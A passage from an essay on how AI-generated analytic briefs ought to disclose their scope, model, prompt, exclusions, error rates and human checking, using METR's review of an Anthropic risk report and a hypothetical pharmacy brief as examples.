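Readers can match evidence to a decision only if they know how the brief was made. METR's reviews are a good model of how to disclose this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin by saying that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review is relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but that it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. Readers therefore know from the start how little the reviewers had seen and how independent the review was.

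The pharmacy's October brief could open with a similar statement:

- Frame and dates: all 100,000 conversations with the online assistant from October 1 to 31. The brief does not cover phone calls or visits to branches.
- Model: the name and version of the model that wrote the brief, and whether the same model runs the assistant.
- Prompt: the exact questions the model answered about each conversation, and the definition of each category, including whether a question about pack sizes counts as a dose question.
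- Exclusions: the number of conversations in clusters too small to report, and anything that staff removed from this version.
- Error rates: for dose questions, a recall of 81% and a specificity of 98%, from 1,000 conversations that pharmacists labelled. Staff have not measured error rates for the other topics.
- Checking: which claims a person compared with the transcripts, which only a model checked, and who could change the text before release.

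Firms sometimes have good reasons to leave out part of this. Publishing a detailed prompt or a minimum cluster size could help an abuser avoid detection, and describing an incident could expose somebody else's security flaw. The firm can still state in the brief that something is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted one incident completely from its August risk report. The company also published a review in which Claude objected that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Readers of the risk report at least know that its list of incidents is incomplete.

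Firms will probably leave the line on error rates blank more often than any other, because it takes the most work to fill in. If the brief prints the blank line beside the percentages, the pharmacy's chief executive can still see, before she puts the 4% on a slide, that nobody has checked it.
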